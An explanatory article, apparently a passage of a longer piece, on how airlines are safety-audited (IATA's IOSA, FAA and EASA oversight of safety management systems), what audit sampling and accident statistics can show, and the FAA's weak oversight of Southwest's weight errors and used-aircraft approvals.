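# Safety audits in aviation and other high-hazard industries: what auditors check, whether compliance predicts safety, and what this means for auditing AI developers

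## What a safety audit is and why industries rely on it

A safety audit is a planned, documented check of whether an organisation's arrangements and practice meet a stated standard. The standard can be a law, an industry code or the organisation's own manuals, and is usually a mixture of these. Airlines, oil refineries, chemical plants and nuclear power stations all undergo such audits. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the practice to the factories of nineteenth-century Britain, where unions pressed for better conditions and workplace audits became one way of holding employers to account. The paper argues that people who want to audit AI systems can learn much from older fields such as accounting and safety engineering.

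A safety audit compares an organization's practice with a standard. It does not measure the chance of an accident, though people mostly want audit results to help them predict safety. A regulator, insurer or passenger who learns that an airline passed its audit will tend to conclude that the airline is less likely to crash, but that conclusion needs more evidence than the audit provides.

### Certification, inspection, investigation and audit

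Take an airline that makes 200,000 flights a year, or roughly 550 a day. Before it could carry passengers it needed an operating certificate from its national regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Certification is that decision: the regulator examines the airline against the legal requirements and grants or refuses permission to operate. (Private auditing firms also "certify" companies' management systems, but their certificates do not license anyone to fly.)

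An inspection is a direct check of equipment, records or work at one place and time. In a ramp inspection, for example, an inspector meets one of the airline's aircraft at the gate and checks its papers, its tyres and the crew's licences. The FAA (2025) tells its inspectors to use ramp inspections of foreign aircraft to judge whether the operator and the aircraft meet international standards. The inspector learns a good deal about the aircraft being inspected, but little about the airline's other 549 flights that day.

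An investigation starts after something has gone wrong and works backwards to the causes. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, requires states to investigate accidents. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents over 370 airlines, found that for investigations from 2019 to 2023, states had completed only 63% of the reports in line with their obligations, and only 19% in Africa.

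The usual vocabulary for audits comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), auditors start with criteria, which are the requirements they will check against. They collect verifiable evidence, compare it with the criteria, record findings and reach a conclusion. ISO also counts recorded conformity as a finding, but in the narrower sense that matters for accidents, a finding is an auditor's recorded conclusion that the organisation does not meet a requirement. Corrective action is what the organisation then does to resolve the finding and remove its cause.

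Suppose the airline's manual requires every pilot to repeat certain training each year. The auditors read the manual, check some training files, question the person who schedules the sessions and perhaps sit in on one. They check only some of the files because, as ISO acknowledges, an audit has limited time and resources, and its evidence generally has to come from samples. But if one file in twenty is out of order, an auditor who draws twenty at random has more than one chance in three of finding nothing wrong.

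### The safety management system

Much of what auditors examine at a modern airline is part of its safety management system (SMS), the documented process it uses to find hazards, control risks, check the controls and assign responsibility. Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations requires US airlines to have an SMS, and since 2024 it has also covered charter and air-tour operators. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024) divides an SMS into four parts, each of which produces a different kind of evidence.

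| Part | What the airline does | What an auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets safety objectives and assigns responsibilities, up to one accountable executive | The policy, the code of ethics, the emergency plan, the list of who answers for what |
| Safety risk management | Describes the operation, identifies hazards, rates the risks and chooses controls | Hazard lists, risk worksheets, records of who accepted which risk |
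| Safety assurance | Checks that the controls work and watches for new hazards | Internal audits, evaluations, incident investigations, employee reports, trend data |
| Safety promotion | Trains staff and tells them about hazards and controls | Training records, safety notices, employees' answers in interviews |

The FAA's guidance illustrates how the parts connect with an invented airline, Flyslow Aviation. A Flyslow pilot reports that the flight management system, the computer that follows the programmed route, turned the aircraft the wrong way on the approach to an airport surrounded by high ground. The crew noticed and corrected the path in clear daylight. Flyslow's managers reason that a crew might not notice at night or in cloud, so they class the event as a hazard. They decide that the aircraft manufacturer is better placed to fix the problem and notify it. The manufacturer investigates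 and notifies the supplier of the navigation database. An auditor who arrives months later can follow the records from the pilot's report to the last notification and ask why the chain ended there.

Outsiders audit an airline's SMS, and Part 5 requires the airline to audit its own operations as part of that system. The airline must also carry out evaluations, which are broader and typically more independent reviews that draw on the audit results. In addition, it must run a confidential system through which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal. The reports are confidential but not anonymous, so a trusted person knows who sent each one and can ask follow-up questions. The FAA wants these reports partly because front-line employees notice things that audit and evaluation protocols may leave out.

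### Who checks whom

The airline's own staff do the checking closest to the work. Under FAA guidance, internal auditors should not audit their own work but may audit that of colleagues in the same department.

In a third-party audit, the auditor belongs to neither the airline nor its regulator. The best-known example is the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which airlines must pass to appear on IATA's registry. The terms vary a little between industries. ISO calls internal audits first-party, audits by customers and other interested parties second-party, and audits by any independent body, including government agencies, third-party. In aviation it helps to treat the regulator as a separate category, because only the regulator can revoke the airline's certificate.

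Inspectors evaluate the design and performance of a new airline's safety management system (SMS) as part of certification. An established operator that introduces an SMS instead submits a declaration of compliance, which inspectors validate during routine oversight, according to guidance from the FAA (2026). The regulator may therefore rely for a time on a declaration it has not yet validated.

National regulators are audited too. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, uses its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme to examine how well states oversee their aviation industries.

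The outer layers rely on the inner ones, so the four are not independent chances to catch a fault. SM ICG's *SMS Evaluation Tool Guidance* (2019), which a collaboration group on safety management wrote for regulators, encourages them to draw on routine compliance audits and inspections when they judge an SMS. This sensibly saves effort, but a hazard missing from the airline's own records can then be missed at every layer above.

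### From prescribed equipment to a required system

Older aviation rules mostly prescribe equipment and actions, such as carrying a certain fire extinguisher or resting the crew for a set number of hours. Many of these rules remain in force, and the FAA says explicitly that a safety management system (SMS) does not replace them. Part 5 adds a different kind of requirement. The FAA says it defines "what must be accomplished but not how it must be accomplished".

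One reason is that the same rule has to fit both a major airline and a charter business with a single pilot, and no one method would suit both. Another is that many hazards are local or new. Nobody drafting a national regulation could have listed the wrong turn at Flyslow's airport, but the people who fly there every day can find it if somebody collects and reads their reports. A third is that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than broken components, according to Mökander, who draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. An auditor would not find these flaws and errors by counting extinguishers.

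This made the auditor's work harder. An auditor can answer yes or no under a prescriptive rule, but a management-system rule requires judging whether the list of hazards is adequate, whether the chosen control suits the hazard, and whether managers act on what they learn. SM ICG has regulators ask whether each feature of an SMS is present, suitable, operating or effective, and only "present", the lowest grade, resembles the old yes-or-no question. The change was gradual. Inspectors were already assessing the design and performance of airlines' systems under the FAA's earlier Air Transportation Oversight System. Financial auditors made a similar change in the 1980s, moving from verifying past transactions towards assessing the processes that create risk.

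ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026) requires states, from 26 November 2026, to have mechanisms for periodically assessing the safety management systems of airlines and other providers and for monitoring their safety performance. Periodic reviews of companies' safety performance were previously only recommended.

When a rule requires an airline to manage its own risks, the airline writes much of the standard that its auditors will use. If it overlooks a hazard, it will have no procedure for that hazard, but it can still pass an audit that compares its practice with its procedures.

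### Why accident records cannot do the job

All this effort would be unnecessary if one could simply look at which airlines crash. For most airlines the numbers are far too small. IATA puts the worldwide rate for 2021–2025 at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. At the recent rate, the airline with 200,000 flights a year would expect one fatal accident in

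5,600,000 ÷ 200,000 = 28 years.

Managers can therefore learn very little about their airline's safety from a clean ten-year record. In ten years the airline makes two million flights, on which it should expect about 0.36 fatal accidents at the world average rate. If accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, it has about a 70% chance of having none. An airline three times as dangerous as the average would still have about a 34% chance. To show from its own record, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no worse than the world average, the airline would need about 84 years without a fatal accident, and in that time it would have replaced its fleet, managers and pilots several times.

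Counting less serious accidents helps somewhat. IATA's definition includes events that cause major structural damage above a cost threshold. By that definition, the five-year average is 1.27 accidents per million flights, so the same airline would expect one about every four years. But only eight of the 51 accidents in 2025 were fatal. More typically, an aircraft scraped its tail on the runway, had trouble with its landing gear, ran off the runway or suffered damage on the ground. An airline that has few of these common accidents may or may not have a low risk of a fatal one.

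Even worldwide death totals vary sharply from year to year. In 2025, two accidents, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, accounted for over 77% of the deaths on board. Aviation has still become safer over the long run. In *Culture follows structure*, Baker (2026) credits the large reductions in harm in aviation, nuclear power and rail to safety management built into the formal structure of organisations. Baker, who chairs the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England, wants hospitals to have the same. He may well be right, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so the falling worldwide rate does not show how much of the improvement came from the SMS.

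Regulators and customers therefore check whether the airline has the arrangements that should prevent accidents and whether its staff use them, since they can observe both every year.

### What must hold for an audit to predict safety

An audit result helps predict accidents only if the standard addresses the real hazards, the auditors see actual practice, and the findings lead to changes that reduce risk.

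Standards fall short when their writers do not know about a hazard, or when conditions change after the standards are written. The FAA expects this and advises airlines to watch any new or revised system closely, since they will probably discover things they had not considered.

Auditors can check documents much more easily than they can observe actual practice. Procedures describe a task (work as documented), but people carry it out under time pressure and with the tools to hand (work as done). Files mostly show work as documented, and staff may behave differently while an auditor is watching. Auditors also depend on the cooperation of the people they audit and, as Mökander notes, often struggle to get the evidence they need. Accident investigators are in a stronger position. Aviation News Online's *ICAO tightens accident investigation rules to boost transparency and independence* describes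 amended international standards, due to take effect in November 2028, that reinforce their right to all relevant evidence without delay. Mökander also warns that an audit can decay into box-ticking, creating a false sense of security that may itself raise the risk.

Someone then has to act on the findings and fix the right problem. When a check turns up a bad result, the FAA wants the airline to establish whether people failed to use a control or used it as intended without getting the expected result. If crews skipped a checklist, the airline corrects that. If they followed the checklist and the hazard still got through, the airline has to go back to risk management and redesign the control. An airline that mistakes the second case for the first will retrain its crews in a procedure that does not work, close the finding, and carry the same risk as before. Baker describes a related failure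 in English healthcare, where national audit findings stay in the audit programme's reports, incident data stay in local risk management systems, and nobody consistently connects the two. He argues that when audit findings do not reach the people who manage risk, the data improve without any improvement in practice. He bases this on years of visiting hospitals as chief inspector and does not measure how often it happens.

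## How an airline is audited: the IATA Operational Safety Audit

The IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) is the airline industry's own audit. Task forces assembled by IATA wrote the first standards in 2002 and 2003. By January 2026 the registry listed 450 airlines, which make about 80% of the commercial flights in IATA's data, according to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). Of these airlines, 344 were IATA members, which IATA (2026) reports is every member able to undergo the audit. Airlines outside IATA can also apply.

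IATA publishes the audit's rules and the accident rates of airlines on and off the registry. Readers can therefore see what an airline has to do to pass and whether airlines that pass have fewer accidents.

### The standards, the auditors and the bill

IATA's *IOSA Standard Manual* page lists the eight disciplines the audit covers: organisation and management, flight operations, operational control and dispatch, engineering and maintenance, cabin operations, ground handling, cargo, and security. Each requirement is either a standard, which the airline must meet to join the registry, or a recommended practice, which is optional.

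IATA takes the technical content of the IOSA standards mainly from the ICAO annexes. Under IATA's *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024), a requirement that draws on both European and US regulations follows whichever is less stringent. An airline can therefore pass IOSA on a point where its own regulator requires more. IATA normally publishes a new edition of the standards each April and applies it to audits from the following January, but it can issue a temporary revision sooner to address an urgent new hazard.

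For most of the programme's history, outside firms accredited by IATA did the auditing, and under IATA's *IOSA Program Manual* (2020) they still vetted candidate auditors. Under the 2024 manual only IATA conducts the audits, so one trade association now writes the standards, picks the auditors and keeps the registry. The airline can object to one of the auditors without giving a reason, if it does so at least 90 days ahead. It also pays IATA the full cost before the audit starts, which matters because experiments in other industries have found that who pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports.

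IATA has some protections against leniency, though the auditors and the people who check them all work within a programme whose customers are the airlines. Auditors sit a test every year, and IATA can suspend them for gross errors. A quality assurance group outside the IOSA management line examines selected reports, and IATA can stop an audit if the airline puts undue pressure on the team.

### Before the auditors arrive

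IATA plans at least 30 auditor-days for a single airline, or roughly six people working a five-day week. The visit takes place at the airline's headquarters or operating base, in a week when the airline is flying.

The airline knows the questions in advance. At least three weeks before the visit, it submits its manuals and a list showing which passage covers each requirement. IATA advises it to audit itself first with the same checklists, leaving enough time to fix any problems it finds. Each auditor then spends at least half a day preparing (the lead auditor spends a full day) and enters a provisional assessment into the audit software before the visit.

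Giving an airline advance notice of the audit is sensible if the purpose is to raise airlines to the standard, because a gap closed before the audit is as useful as one closed afterwards. But notice makes the result weaker evidence about ordinary operations, because the auditors see the airline when it has had the most time and reason to prepare. An unannounced inspection avoids this problem but covers far less.

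### Documented and implemented

For each requirement, the auditors check whether the airline has documented it (written it into its controlled manuals) and implemented it (staff work that way in practice). The airline needs both, because an unwritten good practice may disappear when the person who knows it leaves, and a written procedure doesn't protect anyone if staff don't follow it.

One IATA standard, for example, covers the safety management system (SMS). The version in IATA's sister audit of ground-handling companies, reproduced in SafetyCulture's checklist library, requires "an SMS that is implemented and integrated throughout the organization". The checklist cross-refers to the equivalent airline standard, ORG 1.1.10. Suppose auditors apply this requirement to Flyslow Aviation, the FAA's invented airline whose pilot reported a wrong turn near high ground.

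The documents are the easy part. Flyslow's manual should name the accountable executive and describe how a report becomes a hazard, who rates the risk and who may accept it. To test implementation, the auditors need evidence from people and records:

- They ask the safety manager how the system works, then ask a line pilot and a mechanic how they would report a hazard.
- They take the report of the wrong turn and trace it through the risk worksheet to the letter Flyslow sent to the manufacturer.
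- They compare the maintenance department's hazards with the company-wide list, since "throughout the organization" fails if only the pilots take part.
- They check that somebody looked again afterwards to see whether the wrong turns had stopped.

These steps follow the kinds of action listed for such checklists in TrustFlight's *User Guide V4 Compliance IOSA Style Audit*, such as interviewing, sampling, tracing, cross-checking and observing. IATA also links the SMS requirements to one another, and its *IOSA Audit Handbook* requires auditors to mark the overall SMS standard as unmet if the airline fails any linked requirement.

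That rule is strict about completeness but helps less with quality. IATA also makes an exception to "implemented" for certain designated requirements, where an airline can conform while it is still carrying out a detailed action plan. IATA calls this Active Implementation.

Auditors must interview managers and front-line staff, and observe each activity on a mandatory list at least once. They use a checklist while observing but need not keep the completed copy. When a contractor does the work, auditors visit the contractor if they can, and otherwise check how the airline supervises it. IOSA is still mostly an audit of procedures, and SKYbrary's entry *IATA Operational Safety Audit* stresses that it is not a physical inspection of aircraft.

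### What sixty clean records show

Most of what auditors know about implementation comes from samples. Take an airline with 2,000 pilots. An auditor draws 60 training records at random and finds all of them in order. If a fraction *p* of all the records is defective, the chance of drawing 60 good ones is about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the defect rate is below about 5%. If nearly 100 of the 2,000 pilots had missed their training, a perfect sample would still not be very surprising. In general, *n* clean records put the upper limit at about 3/*n*. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 clean records for this requirement alone, and the audit covers many requirements across eight disciplines.

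The auditor also has to choose the records at random. If the training department picks the files, or if all 60 come from headquarters while the problems are at a distant base, the calculation no longer holds. A correct record shows that the pilot attended the training, but not whether the pilot can still fly the manoeuvre.

Auditors who check a sample are likely to find a widespread fault but may easily miss a rare one. If the airline never ran the course at all, the first file will probably show it. But if crews at an airline with 200,000 flights a year skip a vital check on one flight in a thousand, that happens 200 times a year, and an observer would have to watch about 3,000 randomly chosen flights without seeing a skipped check to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

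### From findings to registration

When an airline falls short of a standard, the auditors write a finding. When it falls short of a recommended practice, they write what IATA calls an "observation" (distinct from observing people at work, which auditors also do). Each finding or observation must cite a specific requirement and the facts behind it, and the auditors discuss it with the airline to try to reach agreement. The airline must correct every finding but can choose whether to correct an observation.

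IATA and the airline must agree on a corrective action plan within 45 days of the closing meeting, and the plan must address the root cause of each finding. A new applicant has twelve months to close all the findings and cannot join the registry until it does. An airline already on the registry must normally close them before its registration expires, or it loses its place. IATA can grant up to 120 extra days in extenuating circumstances. It can also accept a temporary fix for up to 180 days, usually when the permanent fix depends on an outside party. It then adds a note to the registry.

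A reviewer acting for IATA, usually an auditor qualified in the relevant discipline, verifies each correction and records how they verified it. Registration lasts 24 months. During that period, the airline must report accidents, serious incidents, sanctions by its regulator, new aircraft types, mergers and serious financial trouble to IATA within 30 days. IATA can respond with an extra audit or a suspension.

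Because airlines must close their findings, the registry does not show how many each one had. An airline that starts with two findings and one that starts with sixty have the same listing a year later. IATA discourages airlines from presenting zero findings as a sign of a successful audit. This is fair, because a strict audit that leads an airline to fix forty problems may do more good than a lenient one that finds none.

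An outsider would learn much more from the audit report, but it belongs to the airline and is confidential. Another airline can read it only with the owner's permission and after signing a non-disclosure agreement. IATA refuses access to anyone whose legal obligations could lead to publication. Passengers see only the airline's name on a list, with a note if something is unresolved. Anyone testing whether airlines with more findings later have more accidents would first have to persuade the people who hold the reports to share them.

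### What risk-based IOSA changed

IATA's *IOSA Standards Manual (ISM)* page describes the newer risk-based IOSA as replacing a generic audit with one tailored to each airline's risks. New applicants still undergo the full on-site audit. When a registered airline renews, auditors first review its documents and records remotely, then check requirements selected by priority. This leaves more time for the most important requirements, but some lower-priority ones may get little attention in a given audit. The audit's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on whether IATA has set the priorities correctly.

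Renewal audits also include a maturity assessment, which grades how well the airline's important systems work. This helps distinguish a minimal hazard process from an excellent one, since both can pass the test of being documented and implemented. The assessment resembles the scale that SM ICG gives regulators, which rates features from merely present to effective.

The grade has little effect on an airline's registration, however. Under the 2024 manual, an airline renews its registration by closing its findings. IATA shares the maturity results with the airline in a separate report, so passengers do not see the most informative part of the new audit.

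### Are registered airlines safer?

IATA says in its *Fact Sheet* that the difference in accident figures between registered and unregistered airlines demonstrates IOSA's positive results, and in its *Executive Summary* it treats the lower rate among registered airlines as support for standardised oversight.

The 2025 difference is large. IATA gives 0.98 accidents per million flights for airlines on the registry and 2.55 for those off it. Of the year's 51 accidents, 30 happened to registered airlines. The implied numbers of flights are

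on the registry: 30 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 30.6 million

off the registry: 21 ÷ 2.55 ≈ 8.2 million.

The unregistered airlines had 2.6 times the accident rate, but with so few accidents, some of that difference could be chance. If accidents occur independently, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/30 + 1/21) ≈ 0.28, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.5. In 2021–2025, the rates were 0.92 for registered airlines and 2.40 for unregistered ones, again a ratio of 2.6. IATA's yearly averages imply about 120 accidents on the registry and 100 off it in that period, which narrows the interval to about 2.0 to 3.4, so chance alone is not a plausible explanation.

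Rates from different editions of these figures can't safely be compared. IATA originally gave the worldwide rate for 2024 as 1.13 accidents per million flights, but its next edition gives 1.42 for the same year. IATA says that it revised its definition of an accident in 2025 and obtained better data on accidents and flights, but it does not say how much each change contributed. The new rate is based on 54 accidents in 37.9 million flights. At the old rate, 54 accidents would imply almost 48 million flights, so the revision very probably added accidents as well as removing flights. Someone who compared the old rate for 2024 with the new rate of 1.32 for 2025 would conclude that flying had become more dangerous, but on a consistent basis the rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32.

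### Why the gap is not the effect of the audit

The registry would have a better accident record than the rest of the industry even if the audits changed nothing at any airline, because airlines are not assigned to it at random. An airline applies if it can pay, expects to pass and has the staff to correct what the auditors find. IATA then removes airlines that fail to resolve their audit findings and suspends those whose regulator has suspended their operating certificate. Any later accidents at these airlines count against the unregistered group.

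The two groups also fly different aircraft: according to IATA, registered airlines operate largely jets, while the others fly mainly turboprops, which are propeller aircraft and usually smaller. In 2025, turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights and jets had 1.03. But turboprops cannot have made most of the unregistered airlines' flights. IATA's rates imply about 3.7 million turboprop flights that year, fewer than half of the 8.2 million flights by unregistered airlines.

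Suppose that unregistered airlines operated every turboprop flight and that only aircraft type affected accident rates. Unregistered airlines would then have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights and registered ones 1.03, a ratio of 2.3. Aircraft type would therefore account for most of the gap even if the audit had no effect.

This is an extreme case, because some registered airlines fly turboprops. The five-year figures for IATA members also suggest that the turboprop rate is high partly because of which airlines fly them.

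| Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 | All airlines | IATA members |
|---|---|---|
| All aircraft | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| Jets | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Turboprops | 3.70 | 1.16 |

Members have a lower rate for each type of aircraft, so fleet cannot be the whole story. The difference is modest for jets and large for turboprops. (The first column includes the members, so the contrast with non-members is somewhat greater than it looks.)

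Accident rates also vary by region. Over the same five years, airlines based in Africa had 9.37 accidents per million flights, while those in North Asia had 0.18. If the registry covers a larger share of flying in safer regions, geography explains part of the worldwide gap. Within regions, IATA members still had lower rates than non-members in six of eight in 2025, including Europe (0.92 versus 1.96), but higher rates in Asia-Pacific and North Asia. A region's rate for a single year often depends on a handful of accidents, so these regional comparisons are weak evidence.

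National regulators also vary widely in quality, as ICAO's oversight scores show. A capable regulator makes its airlines safer and also makes IOSA easier to pass, since an airline that already meets the ICAO standards has less to correct. Countries with capable regulators also tend to have better airports, weather services and air traffic control. A researcher who simply compared registered with unregistered airlines would attribute the safety benefits of all this to the audit.

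IATA reports accident rates by region and by aircraft type, but its update does not adjust the IOSA comparison for both at once, or for the regulator. A better study would follow the same airlines before and after they joined IOSA, and compare them with airlines that flew similar aircraft under the same regulator and joined later or never. It would need many airlines because accidents are rare.

Registration is still a useful signal. Someone choosing between two airlines and knowing nothing else about them should prefer the registered one, whatever the reason for its better record. An insurer learns less from registration because it usually also knows the airline's fleet and country, though IATA's figures don't show how much less. A government that made IOSA compulsory would have the least reason to rely on the gap in accident rates, and should not expect its unregistered airlines to have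 60% fewer accidents once they had passed.

### The worst recent accidents

The comparison is less clear for fatal accidents. IATA measures fatality risk by adding up the proportion of people on board who died in each accident and dividing the total by millions of flights. A crash with no survivors counts as one. In 2024 the risk was 0.06 worldwide and 0.00 for airlines not on the registry, so practically all of that year's 244 deaths on board, including the 179 on Jeju Air flight 2216 in South Korea, were on registered airlines. In 2025 the risk for airlines not on the registry rose to 0.45, against 0.17 worldwide. Because the comparison can reverse in one year, this measure is of little use for judging an audit programme.

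Air India, whose flight 171 crashed in June 2025, killing 241 people on board, is an IATA member and so was almost certainly on the registry. PSA Airlines, which lost 64 people in the collision over Washington that January, very probably was too. IATA's update does not give PSA's status, but the totals suggest it was registered. The turboprop accidents of 2025 add up to the equivalent of about 3.7 crashes without survivors, and so do all the accidents involving unregistered airlines. The simplest explanation is that unregistered airlines had the fatal turboprop accidents, and registered airlines had the three jet crashes that killed people on board: Air India, PSA and a UPS cargo flight at Louisville. If so, registered airlines accounted for 308 of the year's 394 deaths on board, or 78%, almost exactly their share of flights.

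## How a regulator checks that an airline follows its own safety management system

IATA audits an airline every two years, but the national regulator oversees it continuously. In the United States and the European Union, that oversight includes judging the airline's safety management system (SMS).

### What the rules require

Part 5 of the US regulations (eCFR, *Safety Management Systems*) requires an airline to assess risk when it introduces a new system, revises an old one or develops an operating procedure, and when its own checks reveal a new hazard or a control that isn't working. The airline must also have a process for deciding what level of risk is acceptable, and must name the levels of management that may accept risks.

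The airline therefore decides, within limits, how much risk is acceptable. A low risk rating does not excuse it from obeying any other regulation, a point that inspectors at Southwest Airlines overlooked.

In the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the rule that extended Part 5 beyond the airlines, the agency set different terms for each group.

| Who | Deadline for a compliant SMS | What they send the FAA |
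|---|---|---|
| Airlines that already had an SMS | 28 May 2025 | Nothing routinely, but they must produce evidence on request |
| Existing charter, commuter and air-tour operators | 28 May 2027 | A declaration of compliance |
| Existing manufacturers that hold both the design and production certificates for an aircraft, engine or propeller | 28 May 2027 | An implementation plan for approval, due by 28 November 2024 |

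The manufacturers include Boeing, whose SMS had been voluntary. The FAA proposed that airlines submit their revised systems for acceptance, but dropped this requirement from the final rule. It also gave charter and air-tour operators 36 months to comply, instead of the 24 it had proposed.

Many of them may need the extra time. *Not Just a Date on the Calendar* (Rodrigues, 2026) puts the number of affected charter and commuter operators at roughly 1,848, plus several hundred air-tour operators. Just under half of the 77 respondents to a trade association's survey said they already complied, and about a quarter had barely started or not started (Hill, 2026, *VAI survey*). With so few respondents, the survey is only a rough guide. But the FAA will probably receive many declarations to validate in the spring of 2027.

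The EU rules have the same four parts, because both sets of rules follow ICAO's Annex 19. The EU also requires a compliance monitoring function, which checks that the organisation meets the relevant requirements, and has a separate regulation on reporting safety occurrences. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this arrangement a management system. According to EASA's *Safety Management System and Management System*, a company with several kinds of approval, such as an airline that also runs a maintenance business, can use one system for all of them.

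### What inspectors ask, and how often

FAA inspectors record much of their work in data collection tools, each a set of questions about one part of an airline's operation. Some questions are about design, meaning whether a procedure would satisfy the rule and control the hazard if staff followed it. Others are about performance, meaning whether staff follow the procedure and whether it works.

When checking how aircraft are loaded, for example, an inspector assesses the design by reading how baggage handlers are supposed to count the bags and how the count reaches the pilots. To assess performance, the inspector stands beside an aircraft, counts the bags and compares the total with the figure in the cockpit. Reading the procedure takes an afternoon and covers what is supposed to happen on every flight, while counting the bags checks only one flight.

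No regulator has enough inspectors to check every procedure at every airline, so regulators concentrate on the airlines and activities that worry them most. EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2023), a guide for national inspectors, explains how an airline can earn a longer interval between full rounds of oversight. The airline must have had no level 1 findings (the most serious grade), made its corrections on time, and shown that it controls changes and manages its hazards effectively.

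This frees inspectors to focus on weaker airlines, but they may take longer to notice if a good airline deteriorates. EASA warns that past performance does not guarantee future performance.

When inspectors find a violation, they also have to choose between helping the airline correct it and punishing the airline. The FAA moved towards cooperation in 2015 with what it now calls its Compliance Program. If a violation was neither intentional nor reckless, and the airline is willing and able to fix it, inspectors can agree a corrective action plan instead of seeking a fine or revoking a certificate. Under a related programme, the FAA takes no enforcement action over a violation that the airline itself discloses, if the airline stops it immediately and meets certain other conditions.

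There is a good argument for this approach. Inspectors see a tiny fraction of flights and rely on airlines to tell them about the rest. An airline that expects a fine for every disclosure will disclose less. But the approach depends on the airline fixing the problem and inspectors getting tougher if it doesn't.

### Present, suitable, operating, effective

EASA's guide grades each feature of a management system on the same four-step scale that SM ICG uses. A feature is *present* if the organisation has documented it, *suitable* if it fits the organisation's size, complexity and risks, *operating* if people use it and it produces an output, and *effective* if it achieves its purpose and makes the operation safer.

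The table covers how Flyslow Aviation, the FAA's fictional airline, handles hazard reports such as the one about the wrong turn. The second column summarizes EASA's criteria, and the third lists ways an inspector might check whether the airline meets them.

| Grade | What EASA looks for | Evidence at Flyslow |
|---|---|---|
| Present | A documented, confidential system with responsibilities and time limits | The manual describes how to file a report and who must answer it |
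| Suitable | Staff can reach it and use it easily, and contractors' concerns get in too | A mechanic at a distant base can file a report without asking a manager for access |
| Operating | Staff file reports, trained people investigate why each event happened, and the reporter gets an answer | The inspector picks 20 reports and finds an investigation and a reply for each |
| Effective | Staff trust the system, and managers act on reports promptly and use them in decisions | After the pilot's report the database changed, the wrong turns stopped, and pilots say they would report again |

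An inspector can assess the first grade from a desk. The second requires some knowledge of how Flyslow works, and the third requires records and interviews. The fourth is much harder to assess because the inspector has to judge results.

The number of reports is a poor guide to those results. Suppose Flyslow's pilots reported 40 wrong turns in January and five in June. The new database may have worked, or the pilots may have got tired of reporting a problem that nobody fixed. To tell which, the inspector needs data that does not depend on pilots' willingness to report, such as data from the aircraft's flight recorders.

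The grades also have different consequences. Under EASA's guide, a new organisation should not get its approval unless every process is present and suitable. Once the system is in use, inspectors should raise a finding if a process is still not operating. If a process is operating but not effective, they should normally write only an observation, which suggests an improvement. They should go further only if the organisation keeps ignoring signs that the system is failing, or does nothing to improve it.

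An airline can therefore have a hazard reporting system that does little for safety and still have no finding against it. EASA's reason is that inspectors can issue findings only against the rules, and "effective" is a matter of judgement that an airline could dispute. The guide also advises against using scores to pass or fail airlines, since scores can encourage the wrong behaviour. But someone told that an airline's SMS has no open findings still needs to know which grade its important processes reached.

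### Southwest's weight errors

*FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) describes what happened when inspectors had to judge an SMS without knowing how. It is an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The office began the audit after a hotline complaint about Southwest in early 2018 and an engine failure that killed a passenger that April.

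Pilots need to know their aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, because both affect how it takes off, flies and lands. At Southwest, workers counted and loaded the bags by hand and a gate agent typed the figures into a computer, with errors at each stage. Southwest's pilots filed a growing number of safety reports about these errors, and the FAA opened an investigation in early 2018.

The airline agreed to audit a quarter of its daily flights, investigate every discrepancy over 300 pounds and keep disclosing those over 1,500 pounds. The records contain more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds from March 2018 to July 2019. This count alone does not give an error rate because it does not include the number of flights the airline checked. If the errors came only from the audited quarter, and that quarter was typical, the true total was about four times as high.

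The 1,500-pound threshold came from Southwest. FAA regulations require "accurate" weight data but do not define the word, and Southwest submitted an analysis concluding that smaller errors did not harm safety. The FAA did not accept the threshold as a definition of accuracy, but used it to decide which errors the airline had to report. Southwest still reported between seven and 24 larger errors every month, the worst of which was nearly 7,000 pounds.

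Southwest's analysis may have been right. A Boeing 737, the type Southwest flies, can weigh 150,000 pounds or more at take-off, so 1,500 pounds is about 1% of its weight, though 7,000 pounds is 4 or 5%. The law lets the head of the FAA exempt an airline from a safety rule after deciding that the exemption is in the public interest and provides an equivalent level of safety, but Southwest never had to make that case. The principal inspector accepted the airline's judgement that the risk was low, and added that handling the errors this way would reduce the office's paperwork.

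Inspectors accepted repeated disclosures from the airline while the violations continued. They gave the airline several extensions to find the root cause, then more time to make corrections, even though the principal inspector did not think the airline had found the true cause. The FAA closed its investigation without enforcement action. The errors became less frequent but continued for nearly two years after the agency first learned of them.

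On EASA's scale, Southwest's system for reporting this hazard was operating, since pilots used it and their reports reached the FAA. It was not yet effective, because the errors continued.

### The 88 used aircraft

The same thing happened with aircraft that Southwest bought second-hand, mostly from foreign airlines. Before such an aircraft can carry US passengers, somebody must check its records and inspect it to confirm that it meets US standards. The FAA delegated this to designees, people outside the agency whom it authorises to approve aircraft on its behalf, and Southwest hired them.

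The FAA says the whole process normally takes three to four weeks per aircraft, but the designees approved 71 of the 88 aircraft on the same day the repair station inspected them. They told the DOT Office of Inspector General that they had relied on Southwest's summaries of the records to meet the airline's timetable. The FAA in turn relied on the designees, so the airline's summaries replaced three separate checks.

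Inspectors began to notice faults in 2017, three years after the first approvals. What they and the airline found depended on how hard they looked:

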